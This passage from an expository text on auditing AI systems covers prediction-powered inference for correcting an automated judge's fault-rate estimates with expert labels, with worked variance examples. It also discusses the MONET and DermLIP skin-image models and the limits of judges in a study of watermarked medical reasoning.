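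θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

θ̂ is the estimated fault rate. The judge's label for a case is f(x), and the expert's is y, with 1 for a fault and 0 for none. The left-hand sum covers the N cases with only a judge label, and the right-hand sum covers the n cases with both.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 texts and finds faults in 20% of them. An expert and the judge then both label another 200 texts. The expert finds 20 faulty texts that the judge missed, and the judge raises no false alarms. The correction is 20/200, or 10 percentage points, so the estimated fault rate becomes 30%. The method can therefore correct the estimate even if the judge misses a third of the faulty texts, but it does not show which of the 10,000 texts the judge missed.

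The precision depends on how much the two sets of labels differ:

Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Take a case where the true fault rate is 30% and the judge and expert disagree on 10% of texts, half in each direction. The correction then averages zero, and the calculation goes like this:

- The judge's labels have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Divided by 10,000, this is 0.000021.
- The difference y − f is 1 in 5% of texts, −1 in 5% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10. Divided by 200, this is 0.0005.
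- The total is 0.000521, which gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

With the 200 expert labels alone, the variance would be 0.21/200 = 0.00105 and the standard error 3.2 points. To reach a variance of 0.000521 without a judge, the auditor would need 0.21/0.000521, or about 400 expert labels, so adding the judge improves precision about as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

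More judge labels would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. Even with an unlimited number, the 200 expert labels would give only the precision of 420. A better judge would help more. If Basu's judge disagreed with the physicians on 3.8% of all answers, as it did in the check, 200 expert labels would give the precision of about 1,000. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the check used a sample deliberately balanced by error type.

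A poor judge can make the estimate worse. In the example with a 30% fault rate, if the judge disagrees with the experts on more than 21% of cases, split evenly between false alarms and missed faults, the correction is noisier than an estimate from the expert labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.75, which raises the effective sample size of the 200 expert labels to about 460.

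The method saves the least labeling when faults are rare. If a fault appears in 2% of texts and the judge disagrees with the expert on 2%, split evenly between false alarms and missed faults, the unweighted method gains nothing, although the two agree 98% of the time. The hours saved also depend on how long each label takes. Avoiding 200 labels saves just over three hours if each takes a minute, but 100 hours if each requires a mathematician to spend half an hour checking a proof.

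The expert has to label a random sample from the population the judge labels. If the auditor picks the cases that look most suspicious, the correction will be wrong unless she weights each case to account for how likely she was to select it.

### Labelling skin features automatically

In an image audit, experts spend much of their time naming what differs between two pictures. MONET, a model that DeGrave, Cai, Daneshjou, Lee and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, can do some of this work. Its developers trained it on about 105,000 skin images paired with text from medical articles and textbooks. It converts an image and a phrase such as "blue-white veil" into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. A high score suggests the feature is present, and no dermatologist has to label examples first. The developers found it about as good at detecting features as networks trained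 on dermatologists' labels. They also used MONET to audit a classifier by finding groups of images on which the classifier did badly and listing the features that were unusually common in them.

The larger DermLIP models, which followed MONET, work on the same principle. They were trained on Derm1M, a 2025 data set with about a million pairs of skin images and text, roughly ten times as many as MONET's.

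An auditor could run such a model on both images in every counterfactual pair and compare the scores for each attribute. She would first have to check it on generated images, since it was trained on real ones. It might also confuse features that often occur together, as the diffusion model's control for pigmentation did with blue-white veil. Prediction-powered inference would suit this task, with dermatologists annotating a random sample of pairs and the model scoring the rest.

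This could reduce the 48 hours needed for the skin-cancer audit. Two dermatologists would need about 15 hours at the published pace if they described 100 pairs in their own words, then used the resulting list of features to annotate 200 random pairs. The free-text stage is still necessary because the model can score only the features that someone thinks to ask about.

### Faults that judges and experts both miss

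A judge of written reasoning has the same limitation. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) studied whether watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as AI-generated, damage medical reasoning. The judge checked each answer for a fixed list of faults, including invented terms, misread clues and contradictions. For the model Phi-4 14B, one watermark raised the rate of correct answers with at least one flagged fault from 11.4% to 26.3%, while accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. At one minute per answer, a physician would have needed about 33 hours to review the 2,000 answers for each setting.

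This is a good use of a judge, because Rieff and colleagues knew which kinds of damage they were looking for and checked the judge against two physicians. But the list for single answers has no entry for a dangerous diagnosis that the model never considered. A judge that follows the list could pass thousands of answers with that omission. An expert reading a few dozen answers without a list might notice it, so it makes sense to reserve some of the hours the judge saves for this kind of reading.

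Automated judges also rarely flag cases they can't judge. In the German study, physicians declined to judge answers more often as the questions got harder, but seven of the nine automated judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases. An auditor therefore can't rely on the automated judge to pick out the cases that need an expert.

Prediction-powered inference does not correct the experts' mistakes, because it treats their labels as the truth. For example, if the image generator adds a blotch to every malignant version, the dermatologists and an automated labeller will both record it. The correction is then zero, and the auditor gets a precise estimate of how often the classifier relies on the blotch, even though the classifier may ignore it. Adding the blotch to real photographs and measuring the classifier's output would expose the mistake and take almost none of the dermatologists' time.
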